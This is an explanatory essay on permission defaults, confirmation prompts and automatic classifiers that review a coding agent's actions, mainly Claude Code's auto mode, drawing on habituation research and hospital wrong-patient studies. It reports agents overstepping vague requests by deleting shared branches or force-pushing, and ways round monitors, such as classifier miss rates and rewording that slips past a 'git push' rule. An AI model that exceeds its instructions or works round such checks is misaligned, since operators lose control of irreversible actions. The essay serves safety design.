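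When the operator doesn't say how much of a set the agent may change, the agent should take the narrowest reasonable reading, or list the items and stop. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent looked up the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. Shell commands can also affect more than intended. If a script deletes everything inside a folder whose name is stored in a variable, and the variable is empty, the command targets the top of the disk.

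Reading a request narrowly is the wrong default when doing only part of the job is dangerous. An operator who asks an agent to revoke a former employee's access wants all of it removed, including access to accounts nobody listed. For such tasks, the agent should search widely and report anything it could not check.

Finally, an agent should treat silence as refusal. Since 23 September, when Claude Code asks about an especially dangerous deletion in auto or bypass mode and gets no answer for two minutes, it denies the command and suggests rewriting it, so the session can continue. A careless keypress shouldn't approve a deletion either. In the dialog for deleting a published page, Enter now keeps the page, and the user has to press 2 to delete it. But refusing by default can be expensive when the agent is asking to stop something harmful. If it asks at 2 am whether it may stop a faulty job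 that costs £50 an hour, and nobody answers until 9 am, the job costs another £350. The operator should approve that kind of stop in advance.

### Defaults that disappear when somebody edits them

A designer also has to decide whether an operator's new values add to the built-in ones or replace them. In Claude Code, users can write their own rules for what the automatic checker should block, but they have to include the entry "$defaults" in the list to keep the built-in rules. Without that entry, the new list replaces the built-in rules, including those against production deployments and overwriting shared code history. A user who adds a rule but forgets the entry can therefore end up with far less protection than before.

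Filling in the list of sensitive systems can also remove protection. Until a user fills it in, the checker treats any host with "prod" or "production" in its name as sensitive. Once the user names specific systems, the rules apply to those instead. An engineer who lists the live database but forgets the live payment server may therefore remove protection the server already had. A safer design would add the user's entries to the built-in list and require a separate command to remove any. Claude Code's guided setup does include "$defaults" when it adds blocking rules, which helps people who use it.

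### What Claude Code users did with a cautious default

In June 2026, when Claude Code still asked before most edits and commands by default, many users had found ways around the requests, according to Anthropic's figures:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow-rule for shell commands.
- 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

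The figures overlap and partly measure different things, so adding them would be misleading. The 62% includes people who tried bypass mode once, while the 25% is a share of sessions, and a few heavy users could account for many of those.

The allow-rules were mostly very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% covered a whole programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. If these are shares of all active users, almost everyone who made a rule let the agent run nearly anything. If they are shares of the people who made a rule, about 24% of all users did so. Even 24% is high for a setting meant to make people look at commands.

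A cautious default that interrupts often therefore protects fewer people than its description suggests, and it can leave some of them worse off than a milder one would. An operator who adds an allow-rule to end an afternoon's irritation may forget that the rule is still in the settings file. The data do not show that all cautious defaults fail this way. About half of the users had no shell allow-rule, and a default that seldom interrupts gives people little reason to change it. The shop's refund agent could ask about every refund over £150 without annoying anyone, because hardly any refunds are that large.

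### The change to automatic checks

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, users had to switch it on. In June, people who ran Claude Code through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service still had to opt in. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default a week later for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had saved a different default could keep it, though they might see a one-time prompt to switch.

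Anthropic gave Enterprise customers, and those paying through the API or a cloud service, more time, planning to switch their default to auto mode within about a month. According to the release notes, auto mode became the default on 28 September for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan and provider. On 22 October, Anthropic said that most other Claude apps would follow the next week on Pro, Max and Team. It gave no date for Enterprise organisations in those apps, but promised to email their administrators first.

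The default for unattended scripts changed twice in the same period. On 29 September, scripts that set no permission mode began starting in auto mode if they ran through an outside cloud provider or had usage reporting turned off. On 16 October, Anthropic moved them back to Manual, where the program denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it. A company that ran the same script before, between and after these changes could have had the agent's actions refused, then checked by a model, then refused again. To avoid this kind of indirect mode change, a script should state its permission mode even when the current default is right.

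Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow-rules, which permit any shell command, any program in a given language, or any script run through a package manager. Claude Code consults allow-rules before the automatic checker, so a rule that allows every Python command would let those commands bypass the checker. Narrow rules, such as one for running a project's tests, remain in force. Even a narrow rule can let a command run with a harmful option added after the approved words, so a separate setting sends nearly all shell commands to the checker.

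The suspended rules return as soon as the operator leaves auto mode. For example, an engineer who saved a rule allowing Python months ago might switch to Manual before a delicate job, expecting to approve each command. The old rule would apply again, and Python scripts would run without an approval request or a check. Claude Code's guided setup offers to remove such rules, but a warning when the operator switches modes would reach more of the people who had forgotten them.

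### How other products start

Other companies have made different choices about what an agent does when nobody has configured it.

| Product | What happens without further configuration |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, interactive | The agent reads and edits project files freely, and a second model reviews most other actions |
| Claude Code, unattended | The program denies actions that need approval |
| Codex, in the mode called Default | The agent works freely inside its sandbox and asks before leaving it |
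| Kiro | The agent asks for authorisation |
| GitHub Copilot, business plans | Newly released models are available unless an administrator opts out |

The Codex entry is based on OpenAI's documentation, and the Kiro entry on what Amazon said during the dispute over its December outage. The Copilot entry is about access to models, so it is not directly comparable with the others. It matters to administrators because a new model they forget to configure used to stay off and is now on.

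The same slip can have different consequences in Codex and Claude Code. If an operator's instruction leads the agent to change something outside the project, Codex asks a person, while Claude Code usually relies on its checker. Inside the project, however, Codex can delete a folder in its sandbox without asking, whereas Claude Code's checker normally blocks the permanent deletion of files that existed before the session, unless the operator specifically asked for it. Someone who uses both may expect one to have a safeguard that only the other has.

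GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) also gave administrators 28 days to set the new policy before it took effect, while Anthropic gave Claude Code's subscribers a week. The longer period seems better when a change affects people who have forgotten about a setting, since they need time to hear about the change.

### Whether a default should ask less

The main argument for asking for approval less often is that the alternative was often no review at all. A default that sends risky actions to a checker is a clear improvement for anyone who would otherwise run in bypass mode. Anthropic also cites a study in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. It also had a language model grade real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of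 the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, which weakens the comparison.

The evidence also doesn't fully cover operators' slips, because the grading excluded harm that the user had explicitly requested, which would include a precisely worded slip. Manual approval would at least show the operator the target again before the damage, although a tired operator might approve it anyway. The figures therefore support auto mode as a defence against overreach, but they don't show whether it catches more slips than the old default did.

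Careful reviewers could lose the most when auto mode becomes the default. In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who examines every action. Many such people may never have saved a preference, because the program already did what they wanted. Their settings look the same as those of people who never considered the choice, so a change of default affects both groups. Claude Code shows a notice, which will help users who read it.

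People may also read a default as advice. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had stronger effects when people took them as recommendations. An operator who sees auto mode set as the default could reasonably conclude that its maker considers it suitable for everything, but Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Asking less is probably the right default for everyday coding, where people can reverse most changes and many had already abandoned the requests. An agent that makes payments or changes live systems should still ask about the few actions with serious consequences. Claude Code allows this through rules that force a request even in auto mode. For example, a team can require approval before the agent pushes code to a shared repository. But the rule in Anthropic's example recognises only commands that begin with "git push", so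 it misses the same command written with an option between "git" and "push". To catch that version, the team would have to inspect the full text of each command or have the repository refuse the push.

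## Designing confirmations that catch slips

Requiring confirmation before each push gives operators another chance to check the command, but it doesn't ensure that they check it. Someone who typed 1047 instead of 1074 would probably answer yes to "Refund order 1047?", because the question only repeats what they typed.

A confirmation can catch a slip under three conditions:

- The operator can see the discrepancy. "Refund £42 to Maria Keller for a blue kettle?" would alert someone who has just read Tom Briggs's complaint about a toaster.
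- The operator still holds the original intention. Someone who gets the request three hours into a job may no longer remember which folder they meant.
- The operator judges this particular request and doesn't answer by routine.

All three conditions have to hold at once. The Citigroup trader knew what they wanted to sell and had the correct total on the screen, but clicked "OK" anyway. In the opening case, a prompt reading "Delete the test data?" would fail the first condition because those words are equally right in both windows.

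### How approving becomes a habit

Habitual approval is not a slip if one considers only the keypress, but it looks different one level up. An operator who leaves approval requests switched on presumably intends to read each one and then decide. After enough harmless requests, the sight of the dialog is enough to set off the keypress, and the reading drops out. At that level, habitual approval is a capture error. (An operator who never intended to read the requests has not slipped, and better wording will do little for them.)

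The operator answers automatically out of habit and hardly looks at the dialog because of a related process, habituation. People respond less and less to something they see repeatedly, whether or not they have learned a routine for dealing with it. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured how quickly this happens outside a laboratory. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three Android apps. The researchers told them to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and quizzed them to make sure they knew the list.

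The students saw fewer than five permission warnings a day, and more than a third of the warnings contained a forbidden permission. Even so, among students who always saw the same design, the rejection rate for forbidden apps fell from 87% to 55%. In a second group, which saw warnings whose appearance kept changing, sometimes with animation, the rate fell only from 87% to 76%. Installing a forbidden app had no bad consequences in either group, which may have led some students to conclude that the warnings were empty but doesn't explain the gap between the groups.

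An agent's operator is probably in a worse position than these students. Many operators see dozens of requests a day, and far fewer than a third of those requests are dangerous.

People can become habituated to a warning before they first see it. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports three experiments on how habituation to everyday notifications carries over to new security warnings. Making the warnings look different, or require a different response, reduced the effect. If a request to delete a database uses the same box and the same keys as forty requests to run tests, the operator has in a sense already learned to ignore it.

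Asking "Are you sure?" is unlikely to help, because people who have missed an error are usually sure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers supervised a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code that passed all the visible checks. The programmers fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

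Seeing an agent fail helps people catch later faults, but only briefly. When a task with a hidden fault came right after one in which the agent had visibly failed, programmers fixed 12 of 24 faults. When a trouble-free task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The samples are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but the gap remained after adjusting for difficulty.

### The 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test so far of whether people catch dangerous requests from a coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

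The testers blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. By subtraction, the testers and the check both blocked 137 commands.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
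| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

This table bears on a common argument for using both safeguards, that a person will catch what the software misses. Testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, or about 5%. If the two safeguards had failed independently, testers would have blocked about 16, or 13.6%. They did better on the commands that the check blocked, stopping 137 of 937, or 14.6%.

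People and software therefore seem to have found some of the same things hard to recognise. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a shortfall if each command were a separate draw. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if one obscure command made up most of the 116, the shortfall may reflect that command more than reviewers in general.

Either way, the person added little. The two safeguards together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

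Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation well, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad approval. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

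The study's bigger limitation for designers concerned with slips is that the planted command came from the agent, and the tester had never asked for anything like it. After a slip, the error should be easier to spot because the operator has a specific intention to compare the request with, but it should also be easier to approve because the request resembles something they just asked for. The automatic check would face a similar difficulty, because it treats the operator's instruction as evidence of permission. The study is good evidence that many people don't read permission prompts, but it doesn't estimate how many operators' slips either safeguard would catch.

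### Why people reject more plans

People may well review plans more carefully than permission requests, since plans appear less often and describe the work in ordinary language. But the rejection rates that Anthropic reports, 39% for plans and 3% for permission requests, can't show whether they do.

To compare how well users review permission requests and plans, a researcher would have to plant known errors in both. Anthropic planted them only in commands. Rejection rates alone can mislead because they also depend on how many items deserve rejection. If 3 of every 100 permission requests deserve rejection and users reject exactly those 3, they catch every bad request with a rejection rate of 3%. If 60 of every 100 plans deserve rejection and users reject 39 of those, they miss 21 bad plans even though their rejection rate is 39%.

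Rejecting a plan can also be a matter of taste, which is rarely true of a request to run the tests.

To see what people do with plans, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, 2026) built a plan mode for an agent in Microsoft Excel. They had 24 spreadsheet users complete one task with it and a similar task without it. The tasks were open-ended, such as making a household budget or choosing a holiday from a table of destinations. In plan mode, the agent asked clarifying questions, wrote a plan of up to seven steps, and changed nothing in the workbook until the user clicked a button to execute the plan.

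In tasks with no single right answer, 10 of the 24 participants (42%) changed the first plan they saw. That is close to Anthropic's 39%, although Anthropic's figure counts plans rather than people. Even so, the similarity suggests that a good deal of plan rejection could be about preferences.

Only two participants edited the plan directly in its panel, although 14 praised the option. But participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. In plan mode, they stated an average of 4.1 requirements in reply to questions and only 0.7 after reading the plan. The finished workbooks had similar features with or without plan mode. Kumar and colleagues suggest that automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's suggestions, may have contributed, since users mostly followed the agent's choice of questions and left its plan alone.

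The researchers planted no errors, so the study doesn't measure whether a plan helps people catch slips. The sessions were also short, and nearly all the participants were new to spreadsheet agents. Still, the difference between 4.1 and 0.7 is useful to designers. If the software asks "Which year's invoices?", the operator has to state their intention again, and the software can compare the answer with the original instruction. With a finished plan that mentions invoices-2025 in step four, the reader has to make that comparison.

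### Orders for the wrong patient

The best evidence about confirmations and slips comes from hospitals. Clinicians order drugs and tests by computer, often while caring for several patients at once, and sometimes enter a correct order in the wrong patient's record. This is the same description error as typing a sensible instruction into the wrong agent session.

Clinicians rarely report these slips, so researchers first needed a way to count them. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) searched order logs for "retract-and-reorder" events, in which a clinician places an order, cancels it within 10 minutes, and places it for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. They phoned clinicians soon afterwards to check whether these events were wrong-patient orders, and 170 of 223 (76.2%) were.

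Using this measure, they estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a page about the group's research, gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders and says that one in six providers made the error. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine cases a year for an average hospital.

Adelman and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 4,028 providers and 901,776 ordering sessions. It compared two kinds of confirmation with none.

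| Group | What the provider had to do | Odds of a retract-and-reorder event, compared with no confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| One-click check | Look at the patient's name, gender and age, then click | 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98) |
| Re-entry | Enter the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen opened | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.71) |

Because the events are rare, the odds are almost the same as the rates. With a starting rate of 58 events per 100,000 orders, the one-click check would leave about 49 and re-entry about 35. Re-entry would therefore prevent more than twice as many events as the one-click check, but about 60% would still occur.

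One explanation is that a provider can click by habit but can't enter a patient's initials without thinking about which patient they mean. Another is that re-entry simply takes longer. The trial can't separate these effects, but other hospital studies suggest that the delay accounts for part of the benefit. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a study in five New York emergency departments where prescribers had to wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000.

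A hospital system in the Bronx had staff re-enter the patient's initials and year of birth. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reported 35% fewer events over eight weeks. Some staff said they noticed the wrong patient as soon as the box appeared, before typing anything. Both of these studies compared results before and after the change, so they are weaker evidence than the trial.

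Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* that the measure captures only errors that the clinician noticed and corrected. A wrong-patient order that nobody notices leaves no such pattern in the log. The trial therefore shows that re-entry prevents slips that people would otherwise have discovered within ten minutes, which is long enough for an agent to do a lot of damage. Re-entry may or may not work as well on slips they would never have discovered.

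Data from Spector and colleagues can also help designers choose which detail to confirm. In 2018, clinicians in their health system cancelled 385,965 orders within 30 minutes of placing them. They replaced about 11,500 with an order for a different patient, and about 112,000 with an order for the same patient that changed something else, such as the dose. Not all of those changes corrected errors, but if even a fifth did, wrong details were more common than wrong patients. Re-entering the patient's initials would not catch a wrong dose.

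### Where to put checks in a long task

A clinician places one order at a time, whereas an agent may take thirty steps between instructions. If the operator checks only at the end, an early error can spoil everything after it, but checking every step can take about as much work as doing the job by hand. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats the spacing of checks as a calculation.

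An initial study of eight people supervising real agents found a recurring pattern. The user confirms whether the result looks right. If it doesn't, they inspect the steps to find the first error, tell the agent how to correct it, and wait while the agent redoes the work from that point. The model needs four inputs for each step: the probability that the agent gets it right, and the times it takes to confirm, to inspect and to redo. It minimizes the expected time to finish the whole task correctly.

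Let V(i) be the least expected time still needed once the user has verified everything up to step i. If the next check comes after step j, the expected time is:

T(i, j) = C + P(no error up to j) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D(m) + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. C is the time to confirm, D(m) is the time to inspect the steps one by one up to m, and R(m, j) is the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, the chance of no error up to j is p to the power j − i. The program starts from the last step, where a check is required, and works backwards, choosing at each step the j that gives the smallest T. The formula omits the time to explain the correction, because the user has to correct every error wherever the checks are.

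To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a task has ten steps, and it takes 20 seconds to confirm, 3 seconds to inspect a step and 10 seconds to redo one. The table gives the time spent beyond the agent's first run through the steps.

| Where the agent errs | One check, at the end | Checks after steps 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 136 seconds | 106 seconds |
| Step 9 | 87 seconds | 92 seconds |
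| Nowhere | 20 seconds | 40 seconds |

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Spacing the checks according to the model cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. It saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check was also 38% quicker, because users only had to think about the most recent steps. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the spaced checks to a single one at the end.

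The 13.54% figure probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat, because every run in the comparison contained an error. At the accuracies that Zhou and colleagues assumed for each step (87.5% to 93%), about a third of runs would contain no errors, and in those runs the extra checks would only add time. The case for frequent checks weakens further as agents improve. For a simulated task with 16 steps, the model's recommended schedule has a check at nearly every step when the agent gets 70% of steps right, but only one check, at the end, when it gets 99% right.

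Applying that last recommendation to slips would be dangerous. The model's accuracy figure covers only the agent's errors, and even a perfectly accurate agent will carry out a mistyped instruction. The model also counts only lost time, so a deleted database is just some steps to redo, and it assumes that users who check a faulty result will notice the fault. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that errors can be irreversible, and suggest studying compulsory checks before high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's accuracy.

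The finding about early errors does carry over, at least by analogy. An operator's slip is in the instruction, so it comes before the agent's first step, and every step builds on it. If there is only one check, it should usually come after the agent has worked out what the instruction refers to and before it changes anything.

### When to ask

Each confirmation request makes the operator a little less likely to read the next one, so designers should save them for actions that could do serious harm and are hard to undo. They should also use them only for questions the operator can answer. For example, the software can refuse a refund over the permitted limit without asking anybody, but only the operator knows whether the refund should go to Maria Keller or Tom Briggs.

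A rough calculation helps with borderline cases. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that re-entry took an extra 6.6 seconds in Adelman's trial. For the shop's refund agent, 6.6 seconds of an employee's time at £30 an hour costs about 5.5p. Suppose that one refund in 1,000 names the wrong order, and that re-entry prevents 40% of these slips, as it did in the trial. Each request then prevents 0.0004 wrong refunds on average, so it saves money only if a wrong refund costs the shop more than about £138. Asking about every £30 refund would cost more than it saves, and would also wear down the operator's attention.

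An agent should combine related requests into one confirmation. A single request to approve 300 refunds shows the operator the startling total of £13,500. If the agent asks about each £45 refund separately, the operator never sees that total and is unlikely to still be reading the requests by the fiftieth.

A confirmation request should come soon after the instruction, while the operator remembers what they meant. If the agent has to ask hours later, the prompt should quote the operator's original instruction, because it may be their only reminder.

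### What to show

The prompt should name the action and the object it affects in terms the operator would recognise. For a refund, it should show the buyer's name and the product, because the operator may not recognise an order number. Hospitals have had some success with this approach, even without a confirmation step. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of more than 2.5 million orders, found fewer wrong-patient orders when the record displayed the patient's photograph. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found that photographs were associated with 40% lower odds of a retract-and-reorder event at a children's hospital system. Neither study assigned the photographs at random, so patients with photographs may have differed in other ways.

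Distinctive names can also help prevent slips. Newborns in intensive care often had temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson". When one hospital used the mother's first name instead, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson", the odds of a retract-and-reorder event fell by 36%, according to Columbia University. An operator with agent sessions called shop-db-1 and shop-db-2 could similarly benefit from more distinctive names, even before anyone designs a confirmation prompt.

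The facts in a confirmation should come from the system that the agent is about to change, not from the agent's account. In the sessions that Zhou and colleagues watched, the most common agent error was a mismatch between the agent's account and the state of the system. One agent listed a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th selected. An operator who confirms the agent's description may be confirming something that won't happen.

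A confirmation should show the unusual part first, not at the bottom of a long list as happened at Citigroup, and most of the rest can go behind a link. A serious request also needs its own layout and its own way to respond, so that users don't give it as little attention as they have learned to give routine notifications.

### What to make the operator enter

Re-entry works best when operators have to answer from what they intend to do. Some products make people type the name of the thing they are about to delete but display that name just above the box, so someone in the wrong session can copy it without noticing the mistake. The software should ask first, compare the answer with the actual target, and only then display the target.

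The answer required to confirm an action should also vary from one request to the next. An operator who has to type "DELETE" every time will soon do it as automatically as pressing Enter. Typing the buyer's surname to confirm a refund is harder to turn into a habit because the name is different for each refund.

It makes sense for a confirmation to ask for the detail that operators most often get wrong. The shop could search its logs for refunds that were cancelled and reissued within a few minutes, and see what changed. If it was usually the amount, asking for the buyer's surname would miss most of these slips.

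All of this extrapolates from clinicians to people who operate agents, and from a trial that ended in 2011. The mechanism is probably the same, but the effect may differ in size, particularly for operators who can switch the requests off.

### Rewriting a poor prompt

Suppose the operator in the opening case had typed "delete the test data" in the live session, and the agent had asked for approval like this:

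> Run command: psql "$SHOP_DB" -c "DROP TABLE test_accounts"
>
> 1. Yes  2. Yes, and don't ask again  3. No

The operator would probably approve it. The variable $SHOP_DB hides which database the command will change, and the table's name looks exactly like what the operator asked for. "Yes" is the first option, as on every other request. The second option would let the next deletion run without a request for approval.

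A better version might look like this:

> Permanently delete 4,212 accounts?
>
> A customer signed in to one of these accounts 3 minutes ago.
>
> Type the name of the system you want to delete them from: ________
>
> Press Enter without typing anything to keep the accounts.

An operator who meant to use the test copy might stop at the first or second line, because nobody signs in to a test copy. If they read neither line and type "test", the program finds that the session is using the live database, keeps the accounts and explains why. An operator who wrongly believes that nobody uses the live table would type "live", which the program would accept, but the recent sign-in gives them a reason to reconsider first. The prompt could still fail to stop an engineer who works on the live system all day and types "live" out of habit.

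On the test copy, the agent should delete the table without asking, since anyone can recreate it. The operator would then see this prompt perhaps a few times a year and have little chance to get used to it.

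## Automatic checks on an agent's actions

If operators should seldom be asked to confirm an action, something else has to check the rest. In Claude Code's auto mode, whose design Anthropic described in March 2026, a second language model does this.

Fixed rules settle most actions. The agent can read and search files freely, because doing so can't change anything, and it can run any command that a narrow allow-rule covers. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the operator can review the edits later through version control. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the second model, called the classifier.

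The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the second stage reads the same material again and reasons through it. It works out what the action would actually do, compares that with more than 20 rules about what to block, and checks for exceptions and user authorisation. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the operator.

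The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a wrong decision. Anthropic also tried a version that read only the actions. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked some that users had clearly asked for. The classifier therefore needs to read the user's messages, even though a slip is a mistake in those same messages.

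### What 52 actions can show

The fast filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff. The second stage cut this to 0.4%, or about 40 actions. At that rate, an operator whose agent takes 500 such actions a day would see roughly two wrong blocks, which the agent can usually work around.

The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases of overreach, the share missed rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% (about nine cases) with both stages. The 95% confidence interval for the 17% figure runs from about 9% to 30%. This is good evidence that the classifier missed a substantial minority of such actions, but the sample is too small for fine comparisons. For example, a later version that missed six of 52 similar actions might be no better.

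The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because it came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. Every case involved an agent exceeding its instructions, so the 17% isn't an estimate of the share of operators' slips that the classifier misses.

The classifier does worse on harder tests. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing in which it missed up to 81% of the actions it should have blocked, and 36.8% of actions fell outside its scope.

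### Two vague requests

The requests "clean up old branches" and "cancel my job", both from Anthropic's incident log, show what the classifier does well.

In the first case, deleting branches on the shared server would be hard to reverse, so the classifier needs evidence that the user wanted it. The user didn't say where to delete branches or how old they had to be. The agent chose both itself, so the classifier blocks the command. The agent can then show the user a list, and a reply that names the branches to delete on the server would normally clear the block.

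In the second case, the user didn't name a job, but the agent's command specified one. The classifier can detect that the user never mentioned this job, but it doesn't receive the computing cluster's reply to the agent's query, so it can't distinguish a job the agent looked up from one it invented. If the user had only one job running, the block is unnecessary, as anyone who checked the queue would see. Claude Code reduces such blocks with an exception that lets the agent delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session.

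The classifier only had to detect that the command contained a choice the user hadn't made, not work out what either user meant. Detecting this is harder when a request partly covers the action. In one miss, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

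### Explicit instructions that are wrong

Suppose the small online shop has two branches on its shared server. Nobody needs checkout-v1 any more, and a colleague is finishing checkout-v2 for a launch on Friday. An engineer wants to delete checkout-v1, but the agent is about to delete checkout-v2.

| What the engineer typed | What the classifier can compare | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up the old checkout branch" | The command names a branch that the engineer didn't | Block |
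| "Delete checkout-v2 on the server" | The command matches the instruction exactly | Allow |
| The same instruction, an hour after "Keep checkout-v2 until Friday" | The command matches the latest message but conflicts with an earlier one | Unclear |

The second row is a description error, and the classifier's rules make it look authorised. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier lifts most blocks if the user's message "directly and specifically describes the exact action". A precise instruction with the wrong name therefore passes, even though a vague one from a user with the right branch in mind would fail.

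Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) found some direct evidence for this in *Ajar*. They tested auto mode on a range of actions, many of which the task didn't need. They usually put the instruction to take the action in the system prompt, which holds the agent's background instructions, and auto mode blocked some of the actions. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action they tried. This was a side check on their method, but the result fits the published rules.

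This behaviour is hard to call a defect, because most precise instructions are right. If one in 1,000 names the wrong target, a classifier that refused them all would block 999 correct instructions to catch one slip, and operators would soon turn it off. The classifier is meant to stop the agent from exceeding its instructions, and in the second row the agent hasn't exceeded them.

In the third row, the classifier can check the new instruction against an earlier message that set a limit. According to Anthropic's documentation, a limit stated in conversation stays in force until the user lifts it in a later message, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that a condition has been met. But the new instruction would have the same wording whether it was a slip or the engineer had changed their mind. If the classifier treats it as lifting the limit, the branch is lost, even if the instruction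 was a slip. If not, an engineer who did change their mind has to explain. And if Claude Code has condensed the conversation and dropped the earlier message, the case becomes the same as the one in the second row.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests automatic checks on a related problem, where an action such as a refund is allowed until somebody withdraws permission. Detecting that an action is no longer allowed should be easier than detecting a slip, because the withdrawal is explicit, while an operator who slips has withdrawn nothing and doesn't know they have contradicted themselves.

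To clear a block, the operator has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" isn't enough without the branch. This can help catch some slips because the operator has to state the target again, as with re-entering a patient's initials. But if they copy the name from the blocked command, they will repeat the slip.

### Checks that don't rely on the operator's words

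Absolute prohibitions apply whatever the operator types. In Claude Code, deny rules block an action in every mode, before it reaches the classifier. The classifier also has "hard" rules that no instruction can override. The built-in hard rule covers sending private data outside, and Anthropic notes that a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Most deletions fall under rules that an explicit instruction can override. A team that wants to protect live tables from a mistaken but explicit instruction therefore has to add its own prohibition and find another way to do legitimate deletions.

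A check can also inspect what the action would destroy. The command "git reset --hard" discards changes that a programmer hasn't committed to the project's history. Before running it, Claude Code looks for such changes and shows the classifier whether there are any, so this evidence doesn't come from the operator or the agent. But the reset is also on the overridable list, so an explicit instruction to reset may still go through when there is work to lose. To catch slips, a designer could turn the result of the inspection into a question, such as "Discard changes to 14 files, the latest made 6 minutes ago?"

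*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPER, a system that checks what each command does before deciding whether to keep its changes. CAPER saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, cuts off its network access, runs the command, and records what changed. A model compares a short report of the effects with the user's request. CAPER then keeps the changes or restores the snapshot.

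The researchers tested it on 102 tasks in which a harmless-sounding tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. They paired each task with another that had the same request and command but a tool that really was harmless.

| Check | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
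| The conversation and observed effects (CAPER) | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Only the command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

In one task, the user asked the agent to run a database migration with "make migrate", a command that also dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed the command, but CAPER blocked it because the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration. This kind of error is a mistake rather than a slip, because the operator meant to run the command but was wrong about what it would do.

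CAPER would probably not save checkout-v2, because deleting that branch is exactly what the engineer asked for. Running a command first can only show whether its effects differ from the instruction, so it would miss cases where the operator typed something they didn't mean.

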